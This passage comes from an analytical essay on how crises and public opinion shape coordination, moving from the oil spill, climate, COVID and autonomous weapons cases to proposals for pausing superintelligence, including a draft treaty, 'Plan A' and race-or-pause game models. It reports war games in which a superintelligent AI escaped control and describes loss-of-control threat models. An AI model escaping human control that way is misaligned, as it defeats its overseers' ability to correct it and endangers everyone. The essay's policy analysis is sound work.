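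The *Exxon Valdez* spill fits this description well. On 24 March 1989 the tanker hit a reef in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Congress had been arguing since the mid-1970s about who should pay for spills, and one obstacle was whether federal law should override stricter state laws. After the accident Congress let the states keep their laws, and in August 1990 both houses passed the Oil Pollution Act with no votes against. The act increased shipowners' liability and phased in a requirement for double hulls on tankers. More spills in American waters in the 17 months after the accident had helped keep attention on the bill.

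Those proposals predated the accident, and fifteen years of argument had shown legislators where a compromise might lie. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland compares several kinds of disaster and finds that organised groups make a large difference. Earthquake scientists and engineers had organised and could press for better policy after each earthquake. There was no comparable group for hurricanes, so even very destructive storms led to less debate about prevention.

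Public interest seldom lasts long. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, describes a cycle of five stages:

1. A problem exists, and some experts are alarmed, but the public pays little attention.
2. A dramatic event alarms people, who are also confident that society can solve the problem.
3. They realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up.
4. They become discouraged or bored, or avoid thinking about it, while another problem takes its place.
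5. The issue returns to the background, with occasional revivals.

Downs thought that problems that follow this course generally share three features to some degree: they directly hurt only a minority, they result from arrangements that benefit many or powerful people, and they lack continuing drama. The third stage could arrive quickly for AI, since a pause would cost companies revenue and might deprive patients of new medicines, while the harm it was meant to prevent had not yet happened.

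But the fifth stage differs from the first, because agencies and programmes created during the alarm usually survive it. Downs's example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, set up for President Johnson's War on Poverty. The office has gone, but Head Start, a preschool programme it launched, still exists.

Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested the idea on 2,071 cases in which the US government created, replaced or abolished an agency between 1933 and 1982. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade of activity, which came while public concern was highest or soon afterwards. In five areas where they could make the comparison, activity averaged 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. Counting reorganisations is a crude measure of policy, as they acknowledge, because an agency's work may not change. Their evidence still supports Downs's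 claim that a brief alarm can have lasting effects.

### When opinion changes policy

Politicians can often ignore a large majority if the issue is not salient, meaning that people care little about it compared with other issues. *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983), by Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro, examined 357 changes in American opinion between 1935 and 1979. When policy also changed, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two-thirds of the time, and more often when the shift in opinion was large or the issue was salient. This suggests that opinion influences policy, though an event such as a war can change the minds of voters and politicians at the same time.

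Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page were more pessimistic in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). Across 1,779 proposed policies, they found that average citizens had almost no separate influence after accounting for the views of the well-off and of organised interests, especially business. Even when about 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened only 43% of the time. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien disputed the first finding in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017). Using the same data, they found that rich and middle-income Americans agreed on about 90% of proposals, and that the rich won only slightly more than half of the remaining cases. Their criticism does not affect the 43% figure, which shows that the American political system makes change difficult even when most people want it.

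Business groups have their greatest advantage when few people are watching, according to Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011). Culpepper studied rules on company takeovers in several rich countries. Managers usually got the rules they wanted while the subject stayed technical and obscure, but had more trouble once it became publicly controversial. More public attention can therefore change policy without changing anybody's opinion, because politicians expect voters to notice what they do.

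Sometimes strong public agreement and intense attention are not enough to pass a law. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. The Monkey Cage's *Mass Shootings, Gun Control, and Short Attention Spans* (2012) quotes the political scientist Danny Hayes, who expected news coverage to surge and then decline as usual, unless new events kept journalists interested. About nine in ten Americans supported background checks on more gun buyers, but in April 2013 a proposal to require them received 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed.

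The oil spill bill also had opponents, but few voters cared deeply about single-hulled tankers, whereas the opponents of gun control were well organised and likely to remember a senator's vote at the next election. For the same reason, a forecaster could not predict a law just from a poll showing that 80% of people want AI to slow down. The forecaster would also need to know how many of those people would change their vote over the issue, what the AI companies and their allies would do, and how many separate bodies could block the proposal.

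Most of this evidence comes from the United States. It may be a poor guide to China, where leaders do not face competitive national elections, though they may still worry about unrest.

### Proposals ready before the alarm

The models give some support to people who expect a sudden shift in public mood about AI. Such a shift could happen even when polls show little concern, because small changes can set off a large response and some people may be hiding their concern. But the models do not show that enough hidden concern exists, or that people would direct it at the danger of losing control over superintelligence.

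Timing is an equally serious problem. The Oil Pollution Act became law 17 months after the spill, although Congress had already argued about its contents for about fifteen years. The NPT took ten years from Ireland's first proposal to signature. If public attention to AI lasts only a year or two, governments may have time to pass a domestic law that somebody has already drafted, but they are unlikely to have time to work out from scratch how to monitor computer chips and who may inspect them.

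A fairly small number of people can do much of that work beforehand. The 2025 draft treaty on superintelligence is an early attempt. But other groups can gain the same advantage by preparing. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act within seven weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks, and it included surveillance powers that officials had wanted for years. After an AI disaster, the most readily available proposals might concern surveillance, military control or protection from foreign competitors, and politicians in a hurry could choose those instead of a limit on the most dangerous systems.

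## 1992 to 2026: wide concern without effective coordination

Climate change has had draft proposals, scientific agreement and public concern for decades, yet emissions are much higher than when governments first promised to limit them. It therefore tests whether broad agreement is enough by itself to produce coordination, which the nuclear and ozone cases could not. COVID-19 and the talks on autonomous weapons test the same claim under different conditions. Nearly everyone felt the danger of the virus directly, while most people have probably given little thought to autonomous weapons, even though they dislike the idea.

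### Climate opinion and climate emissions

In 1992 more than 150 governments signed a UN convention in Rio de Janeiro that aimed to prevent dangerous interference with the climate. The best evidence on world opinion comes from the Global Climate Change Survey, for which Gallup interviewed 129,902 people in 125 countries in 2021 and 2022. Those countries hold 92% of the world's population and produce 96% of its greenhouse gases. Gallup chose people at random, usually about 1,000 per country, and spoke to them by phone or in person.

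Of those people, 89% wanted their government to do more about global warming, and 86% thought people in their country should try to fight it. A smaller majority, 69%, said they would give up 1% of their household income every month to help. More than half of respondents were willing to do so in 114 of the 125 countries.

Fossil fuels and cement released about 22.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 1992. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* projects 38.2 billion tonnes for 2026, about 70% more. That is slightly less than in 2025, partly because the conflict in Iran cut oil use. But emissions from forests and peat fires rose, and Katz-Rosene (2026), in *Humanity on track to emit more CO2 in 2026 than ever before*, points out that the combined total is the highest of any year. The survey shows that near-unanimous support can exist while emissions stay close to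 their peak, but it can't prove that majorities were ignored for thirty years, because it doesn't cover what people thought in 1992.

Free riding explains part of the gap. A country that produces 1% of the world's emissions pays the full cost of its own cuts, while 99% of the emissions that harm it come from elsewhere. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. The Kyoto Protocol, which governments adopted that December, set binding targets for rich countries only, and the United States never ratified it. In Paris in 2015 nearly every government accepted a common goal of keeping warming well below 2°C, but each chose its own target, with no penalty for missing it.

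Cost explains more of it. People in the richest fifth of countries were less willing to give up 1% of their income than people in the poorest fifth (62% against 78%), although rich countries emit far more per person. The survey answers did match behaviour to some extent, since Americans who said yes to the 1% question gave 43% more to a climate charity when researchers offered them real money to divide. But answering a survey or giving away part of a windfall is easier than paying more for petrol every week. France cancelled a planned rise in fuel tax in December 2018 after weeks of protests. A month earlier, voters in Washington State, one of the greener parts of the United States, had rejected a fee on carbon.

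Organised opposition drew more attention to these costs. Oil companies and their allies spent more than $30 million to defeat the Washington measure. From 1989 to 2002 the Global Climate Coalition, a lobby of American oil, coal, car and other companies, campaigned against binding limits and publicly disputed climate science. The companies that would lose from a carbon limit knew who they were, while the people who would gain were spread across the world and many had not yet been born.

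The survey also found that people underestimated how willing others were to contribute. On average they guessed that 43% of their compatriots would give up 1% of their income, 26 points below the true figure, and the average guess was too low in all 125 countries. This resembles the hidden opposition in Kuran's model, except that nobody had to conceal anything. People who thought others were more willing were also more willing themselves, by 0.46 percentage points for each extra point. If the belief causes the willingness, correcting it everywhere could raise the share willing to contribute from 69% to about 81%. But people may assume that others are like them, in which case correcting the guesses would have much less effect. It is also unclear how much such a rise would achieve, since 89% already favour more government action and that has not been enough.

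### A shared loss with an unknown trigger

Countries should free ride less if slightly too much pollution would bring disaster on everyone. Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* shows that if countries know how much pollution would cause the disaster and badly want to avoid it, a treaty can hold without outside enforcement, as in the earlier example of three countries able to build a dangerous technology.

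In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this with 40 groups of ten German students. Each student could contribute up to 20 chips to a common pool. The first ten cost 10 cents each and the other ten €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the pool fell short of a trigger point, each member lost €15 from a separate sum of €20. Before contributing, the students could propose a group target and pledge an amount, but neither was binding.

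In one version, the students knew that the trigger point was 150 chips, or 15 each. A student who expected the others to give 15 had good reason to do the same, because holding back one expensive chip would save €1 but cost €15.05. Most of these groups avoided the loss. Groups also did well when they knew the trigger point but knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, because holding back would still cost far more than it saved.

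In another version, the trigger point could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, with every value equally likely, so each chip above 100 lowered the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That reduction was worth 15 cents (1% of €15) to each student, and every chip also returned 5 cents to each of them. An expensive chip therefore cost €1 and was worth 20 cents to the student who contributed it, but €2 to the group of ten. The group would have done best by contributing everything, but each student did better by keeping the expensive chips and hoping that others would pay. The cheap chips alone could not get the pool above 100, so students had little reason to contribute those either. These groups fell so far short that the loss was almost certain.

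*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that other experiments have since produced the same collapse, though an uncertain threshold still led to more cooperation than no threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, predicted a sharp dividing line in the amount of uncertainty and found that groups behaved very differently on either side of it. With the payoffs above, the line is where the possible trigger points span about 16 chips. When the range is narrower, one chip changes the odds enough to be worth buying. Barrett told Climate Central that scientists will never know the climate's danger points precisely enough to remove the incentive to do too little.

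The same problem could affect AI, because nobody knows how capable a system can become before people lose control of it. If developers agree that some level of capability would be fatal but differ widely in their estimates of it, each can tell itself that one more model adds only a little risk, much of which falls on other people, while it keeps the profit. Agreement that superintelligence is dangerous would not remove this temptation, but a specific and widely accepted warning sign might, if it appeared before the danger did.

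The experiment gives only limited reason for pessimism about extinction, because the students had just €15 at stake. If they had stood to lose €95 or more, buying each expensive chip would have been in the student's own interest, even with the trigger point anywhere between 100 and 200. A government or company that believes its own survival is at risk is in that position. So uncertainty about where the danger lies is most harmful when the parties also doubt how bad it would be, or expect others to bear the worst of it. Real negotiators can also watch one another for years and change their plans, which the students could not do in a single round.

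### COVID-19 and the Pandemic Agreement

By April 2020 governments had told roughly half of the world's people to stay at home. Few dangers have alarmed so many people at once, and the alarm produced some quick results. Chinese scientists had published the virus's genome in January, governments spent billions on vaccines before anyone knew whether they would work, and regulators approved the first ones before the end of the year.

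Governments then competed for the doses. By December 2020 rich countries with 14% of the world's population had bought 53% of the most promising vaccines, and Canada had ordered enough to vaccinate its people several times over. An international programme called COVAX was supposed to share vaccines fairly and aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021. It delivered fewer than half that many, partly because India, home of its main supplier, held back exports when infections surged there that spring. At the end of the year fewer than one in ten people in the poorest countries had received a dose.

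More alarm would probably have made governments less willing to share vaccines, because a dose given to one person is not available to another and politicians answer to their own frightened voters. Vaccinating the most vulnerable people everywhere first would probably have saved more lives, but few governments could have justified the wait to their healthy citizens. Similarly, many Americans in 1946 understood how dangerous the atomic bomb was and wanted to keep it for themselves.

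In December 2021, governments agreed to negotiate a treaty to handle the next pandemic better. They missed their first deadline, in May 2024, and adopted the Pandemic Agreement a year later, after the United States had withdrawn from the talks. In the committee vote, 124 countries voted in favour, none voted against and 11 abstained.

Governments had still not settled the hardest question, which was how to share dangerous pathogens and the products companies make from them. Poorer countries, which are often the first to find a new virus, want a guaranteed share of vaccines in return for samples and genetic data. Countries with large drug industries want quick access to the samples and data without heavy obligations on their companies. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would make about 20% of their output available to the World Health Organization in a pandemic, at least half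 of it as a donation. But governments left the details to an annex for later negotiation. Countries cannot sign the agreement until governments have adopted the annex, and it then needs 60 ratifications to take effect, so adopting the agreement in 2025 did not oblige anyone to share vaccines.

Chesterman (2026) argues in *Architecture Without an Architect* that major changes in global institutions require a crisis, such as the world wars that led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. But he also cites the ozone treaty as an example of swift action, which suggests that a crisis is not always necessary. Even an enormous crisis may produce only modest change, as COVID-19 did.

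Soares's explanation, that a shock helps only when a system is already close to working, fits much of this. In *How much to update on recent AI governance moves?* he mentions friends who drafted pandemic preparedness bills after COVID-19 and could not find a sponsor in the House of Representatives. He also imagines other worlds that came out of the pandemic building vaccine factories and practising by eliminating the common cold. He thinks, while joking that this is "an unobservable fact about the multiverse", that those worlds were much better prepared at the start.

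The joke points to a real weakness, since anyone can explain the result of a shock afterwards by saying the system must have been close to reform or far from it. The claim is useful only if somebody can measure closeness beforehand. That was possible for the *Exxon Valdez* spill, because Congress had been arguing over nearly finished bills for years. Pandemic preparation was neither as close to reform as that nor far from it. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples because it could not afford the vaccines that foreign companies might make from them, and in 2011 governments agreed on a system for exchanging flu samples for a share of vaccines. The Pandemic Agreement would extend that idea to other diseases. So the shock did lead governments to continue work they had already started, though slowly and without the largest economy.

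Applied to AI, Soares's argument implies that a disaster would push governments towards whatever arrangement they are already closest to. In 2023 he thought that was some kind of international speed limit, which he expected to gain little time and provide little protection. Habryka was less sure reactions would be so mild. He thought people who ignore a danger for a long time and then suffer from it may overreact, as Americans did when they hunted for communists. In 2020 many governments went from doing very little to closing schools and borders within weeks, which fits his description, but the urgency did not last until the treaty was finished.

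### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack. Polls have found majorities against them for almost a decade. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* (2019) reports that opposition rose from 56% in January 2017 to 61% in late 2018. Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) again found 61% opposed, with 21% in support, among 20,505 adults in 28 countries. According to The Defense Post's *Opposition to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Remains Strong*, opponents outnumbered supporters in every country except India. Swissinfo's *Poll* describes a YouGov poll of ten European countries in which only 13% thought their government should not support a ban.

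Campaigners against the weapons paid for these polls. The Ipsos surveys were also conducted online, so their samples probably underrepresent poorer people in poorer countries. More importantly, the polls do not measure how much people care, and many respondents may never have thought about the subject before being asked. Autonomous weapons therefore provide good evidence about whether broad disapproval leads to coordination, but little about whether alarm would.

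Governments decided in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Ten years later they asked a group of experts to draft elements of an agreement. By September 2026 more than 70 states accepted that draft as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In October 163 states supported a UN General Assembly resolution on the weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The Assembly can pass resolutions by majority vote, but they aren't binding.

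The convention has 128 members and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. At its conference in Geneva that November, 98 states supported a legally binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how little the final text reflected that support. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the changes in wording are specific enough to follow.

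Early in the week a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening other delegations had proposed weaker wording for its main terms, such as "consider and formulate" in place of "negotiate". At about two on Saturday morning the proposal was for an "instrument" that would include prohibitions and restrictions but might not be binding. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions. By half past three both had been removed, and the conference agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling this a "significant achievement". The agreement sets 2028 as the date for a possible accord, but Russia or the United States can still veto any binding rule.

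The consensus rule explains why there is no treaty text, but it only partly explains the lack of restraint. Under majority voting, the 98 states could have started negotiations, and Løvold suggests that governments that want a treaty should now negotiate one elsewhere, as the campaign against land mines did successfully in the 1990s. However, Russia and the United States are among the leading developers of autonomous weapons, and a treaty they refuse to join would not bind them. It might still make the weapons less respectable and discourage smaller countries from buying them.

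War has also weakened the objections of governments that dislike such weapons in principle. Chesterman notes that many have quietly tolerated Ukraine's use of them because they sympathise with its defence against Russia. Exceptions for a favoured side make it hard to establish a rule.

### Cheap substitutes and decisive actors

Someone who expects a few governments to restrain AI can reply that climate, vaccines and weapons were unusually hard cases. The ozone treaty was easier because most customers would barely notice the cost of substitutes, and it could start with the small group of countries that mattered most. On this view, the three failures are weak evidence of how governments would handle a danger under better conditions.

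The point about decisive actors is the weaker half of the reply, because all three cases had fairly few of them. China produces 32% of the world's fossil emissions, and China, the United States, India and the European Union together produce about 60%. According to *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change*, cutting emissions could be in a large emitter's own interest if it were confident that enough others would cut too, but an uncertain threshold undermines this. China and the United States did announce climate targets together in 2014. Gosnell and Tavoni (2017), in *A bargaining experiment on heterogeneity and side deals in climate negotiations*, say that many people read the announcement as an attempt to encourage less willing countries before the Paris talks. The announcement probably helped produce the Paris Agreement, but the United States has since left it twice.

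A handful of countries likewise made most of the COVID-19 vaccines, and a handful lead in autonomous weapons. Because there were so few, one or two could block an agreement by refusing it. A small group is an advantage only if its members want the restraint or others can pay or pressure them into it. The three governments that mattered in 1963 wanted the test ban, but in 2026 at least two of the governments that mattered most did not want binding rules on autonomous weapons.

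The argument about substitutes is more convincing. In 1992 there was no cheap replacement for coal and oil. As solar and wind power and electric vehicles became cheaper, growth in total carbon dioxide emissions slowed from 1.7% a year in the previous decade to 0.3% a year in the latest, according to the Global Carbon Project. Clean technology now meets two-thirds of the increase in energy demand. Armies have no equally good substitute for a drone that can find its target after the enemy jams its radio link, and frightened people in 2021 had no substitute for a vaccine.

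But cheap substitutes depend partly on public concern. From 2000 Germany guaranteed high prices for solar electricity, partly because its Green party was in government, and the resulting demand helped Chinese factories expand and cut their costs. Concern among German voters therefore helped lower emissions in countries whose voters had never heard of the policy. This took about twenty years, much longer than many people who fear superintelligence think they have.

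## 2015 to mid-2026: whose agreement would be enough for AI

A few companies, nearly all American or Chinese, build the most capable AI models. Judged only by the number of decisive actors, AI is more like the 1963 test ban than climate change. Between 2015 and 2026, people who feared superintelligence went from asking for research to drafting treaties. They disagree about who would have to accept one.

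### From research grants to a call for prohibition

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, held a meeting in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and people worried about superintelligence. Thousands of people signed an accompanying open letter calling for research to make AI safe and beneficial, and Elon Musk gave $10 million to fund that research. The letter did not ask anyone to stop building anything, which probably made it easier for AI researchers to sign.

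Slowing AI down was an unpopular idea for years afterwards, even among people who feared it. When Grace argued for considering it in December 2022, she complained that her colleagues worked hard on alignment despite its enormous difficulty but dismissed slowing down as hopeless. She thought they imagined coordination as a global agreement that every country would always be tempted to break. She countered that the whole world coordinates on not eating sand, because hardly anyone would gain from eating it. If building superintelligence is likely to kill its builders too, spreading good information might achieve much of what a treaty would. She also doubted that everyone needed convincing. She guessed that persuading the ten most relevant leaders of AI laboratories would produce a decent slowdown, though she admitted having little evidence.

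ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published another open letter, asking all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. No leading company paused, and Musk announced his own AI company that July.

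At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. They promised to keep talking but accepted no limits. Britain and the United States also set up institutes to test AI models for safety.

Governments had lost much of this interest by the Paris summit of February 2025. President Trump had cancelled the 2023 AI executive order on his first day back in office, and Vice President Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement, although it contained little about catastrophic risk and no limits on development. A few days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

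In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories, who include Bengio and his fellow pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, want governments to ban superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. They make consensus a condition for building superintelligence but not for stopping, so continued disagreement among scientists would keep the ban in place. The Statement does not specify who would impose the ban.

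Critics focused on that gap. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes a writer at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, who thought an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Shortly after the Statement came out, he pointed to a plan by the Chinese company Alibaba to invest more than $53 billion on the way to superintelligence.

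### A ban run by two governments

In November 2025 four researchers at Soares's institute published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which sets out how a ban might work. The United States and China would form an Executive Council that decides only by consensus. Other countries could join and suggest changes, but an amendment would take effect once the council agreed to it.

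The main limits apply to training, the process of tuning a model's parameters on data. The draft measures the size of a training run in FLOP, meaning the total number of arithmetic operations:

| Size of training run | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |

The draft's limits are low enough to ban new training runs that use as much compute as the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model, roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Further training of existing models would have a lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP.

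Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At their full theoretical speed, they perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would need two years to reach the upper limit and about a week to reach the lower one. Inspectors could therefore prevent the largest secret runs much more reliably than the smaller ones.

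The draft also estimates how long smaller coalitions could pause before losing their lead. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused without enforcing the ban elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. Nobody knows how much longer it would then take to get from today's best models to superintelligence.

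The four researchers conclude that the halt must cover every country. They expect most governments to follow the two leaders in return for security and access to approved AI, and they propose export controls and sanctions against those that refuse. As a last resort, members could sabotage, seize or bomb facilities, including in countries that never joined. Unlike the treaties in Barrett's model, this one could not survive if outsiders carried on as before. Only two governments would need to agree at the start, but all the others would have to comply, even if they had not agreed.

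The researchers wrote that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to accept such an agreement. They believe leaders would act if they understood the danger, and they suggest starting with less demanding steps, such as transparency. Their plan therefore depends on a shift in mood, mainly among the leaders of these two countries.

### Plan A

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for a 2025 scenario in which AI causes human extinction or a permanent concentration of power. In July 2026 the group published *AI 2040*, which presents a scenario called "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China reach a deal by 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Larsen, speaking for the project, told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that the aim was to spread the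 change over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

Plan A allows much more AI than the draft ban does. Companies would keep improving their models under a ceiling that both governments raise together, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts. Those models would do much of the research on aligning their successors. Laboratories would publish their training methods, and both governments would monitor nearly all AI chips.

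In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo explains that under the deal, the United States would give up its lead in algorithms, because China could read the published methods, but would keep its lead in computing power. He thinks Chinese leaders probably do not take loss of control very seriously now and believe that time is on their side. They might accept a deal if they came to fear the technology or realised they would not catch up.

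In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that a shared danger does not determine who comes out ahead. A deal that gave China access to American algorithms might attract Beijing, but Washington might reject it for the same reason. If the United States kept a decisive lead, Beijing might see the deal as a way of holding China back. Kokotajlo answers that diplomats can adjust the concessions until both sides accept. That is possible, but there may be no version both would accept, especially if each government expects to win the race.

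People involved with the plan also differ on how much other countries matter. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the plan's text, calls including them "a nice gesture" that is not strictly necessary. Kokotajlo thinks the deal cannot stay bilateral for long, because other countries also have AI programmes and essential roles in the chip supply chain. He would consult them from the start and include most major countries within a year or two. His view seems more realistic, since advanced chips depend on factories in Taiwan and machines from the Netherlands. In *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a reply from the plan's side defends leaving many decisions to case-by-case negotiation and invites critics to propose a better structure.

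The plan estimates a 5–20% chance that something like it will happen. Kokotajlo thinks that even if it did, there would still be about a 15% chance of catastrophe. His team has run about 100 war games, in which people play governments and companies during the arrival of powerful AI. In quite a few of them, the United States and China agreed to a drastic shutdown, but usually after a superintelligent system had escaped control. Soares had likewise expected the world to change its mind only when no time was left.

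Kokotajlo has since changed his mind and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies before approaching China. For example, it could require them to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research and training, down from perhaps half now. He guesses that this would slow progress by 25% or 50%. He also thinks it would slow China, whose developers copy much of what American companies discover. If so, an American pause might gain more than the six months in the draft agreement, because a Chinese company that caught up would have nobody ahead of it to copy.

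The same group describes Plans B to D, in which fewer parties agree. In Plan B, the American government takes the danger seriously but spends heavily on racing China. The AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* rates Plan B much more dangerous than Plan A, partly because it is unclear how such a race would end. Alarm about AI could therefore lead a government to speed up its development, as Stalin sped up the Soviet bomb program after Hiroshima.

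### Four company heads and the leader of China

The smallest proposed group has five members. In *An easy coordination problem?* (2026), Grace notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all say AI could be a huge danger to humanity, and she asks what exactly would stop them from agreeing to pause. They are rich, well connected and used to solving hard problems, so she thinks they could probably get the other necessary people to cooperate. One of those people is the leader of China, and she asks whether anyone has seriously tried to talk to him.

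She is right that many people assume such talks would fail but don't describe how. But company heads have less freedom than she implies. Investors can replace some of them, employees can leave for a competitor, and competition law may restrict agreements between rivals to hold back a product. Meta and other companies could continue unless a government stopped them. The four might be able to start a pause without much public support, but they would soon need governments to extend it to everyone else. The four companies' endorsement could help persuade those governments, as DuPont's support helped the ozone treaty.

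### When a pause pays

All these plans require parties to stop when they could keep racing. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Grace argues that the fact that people are racing does not prove that racing is in their interest. She compares AI developers to cities hurrying to pull a wooden horse through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether it contains treasure or soldiers.

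Her 2022 essay uses a simple game to show how the danger changes the incentives. Two players each decide whether to build a weapon, which costs 1 unit. If only one builds, the builder takes 10 units from the other. The danger is then added as a 50% chance, if anyone builds, of a disaster in which everyone loses 10 instead. A player who builds alone now loses 1 on average, so building is worse than doing nothing if the other player holds back. But if the other player builds, holding back loses 10 and building loses 6 on average. Each player therefore does best by copying the other.

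With these payoffs, a player should build alone if the chance of disaster is below 45%, and should never build if it is above 90%. Grace made up the payoffs, so the percentages are not estimates for AI, but the example shows that the same two rivals can face different incentives depending on how dangerous they think the technology is.

Roussel and colleagues developed a more detailed model of two states. Each state either races or pauses, and four quantities determine which choice pays:

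- the capability gap, which is how far one state is ahead
- the winner's advantage, *W*, which runs from 0 if losing safely is as good as winning to 1 if the winner takes everything
- the cost of losing control of superintelligence, *C*, measured against a safe win worth 1
- technological uncertainty, *σ*, which makes the outcome of the race harder to predict

They assume that a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, which would be disastrous for both states. In surveys of AI researchers, the median estimate for extinction is around 5%, but between 38% and 51% of researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. The 15% figure is a judgement based on these surveys, and the respondents may be badly wrong.

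Their appendix contains the formulas needed to work an example. Take two equally capable states with *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1. If both race or both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one races, its chance rises to 82%. Suppose that losing control costs 5 times what a safe win is worth. A state that races against a pausing rival then has an expected payoff of

0.82 × (0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5) ≈ 0.08

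The other payoffs follow in the same way:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pause | 0.50 | −0.43 |
| Race | 0.08 | −0.33 |

For each state, pausing is much better than racing if its rival pauses, and racing is slightly better if its rival races. Both would prefer a mutual pause, but each has to believe that the other will keep to it.

Pausing in response to a rival's pause becomes worthwhile when

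*C* ≥ (*W* / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/*σ*)) × *q* − 1

where *q* is the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice. In this example *q* is 0.5, so the minimum cost is about 1.6. A similar formula gives about 8.9 as the cost above which a state should pause even if its rival races.

Roussel and colleagues call the possible situations "worlds". In Preemption, which occurs here when *C* is below 1.6, both states race. In Trust, when *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, they may either both race or both pause. In Safe Harmony, when *C* is above 8.9, both pause. The fourth world, Subversion, appears when one state is well ahead. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both states make the same choice, and *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader does best to pause, while the state behind does best to race and try to overtake it.

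More uncertainty makes pausing easier, because a state that races is less sure to win. In the example with equal states, doubling *σ* to 0.2 lowers the two limits from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2. A smaller winner's advantage also helps, so an agreement to share the benefits of AI could make a pause more attractive.

The model may also overstate the value of pausing. When both states pause, one still wins and gets the full benefit with no risk of losing control. This in effect assumes that the pause lasts long enough to solve the safety problem completely. If alignment research made little progress during the pause, as Soares feared, the payoff would be lower. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that more players would probably make pausing less attractive, and that real governments make a series of decisions rather than one.

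### From public worry to government policy

Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as damaging, so a moratorium may be closer than people assume. They cite the letters and polls of 2023, including a poll in which 43% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. They take the 2023 executive order, the Bletchley Declaration and the safety institutes as signs that this concern changed policy.

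This is the weakest part of the argument. The surveys cited asked different questions, so they show that many people were worried but not that worry was rising. The account of government action also leaves out the Paris summit and the cancelled executive order. A government that creates an institute to test AI models has not necessarily changed its mind about racing, since testing is useful to a country that wants to stay ahead.

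AI also mattered little to American voters. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash*, AI made no difference to the 2024 presidential election and was missing from Gallup's list of the most important issues. However, the article predicts that AI will be the top issue in 2028.

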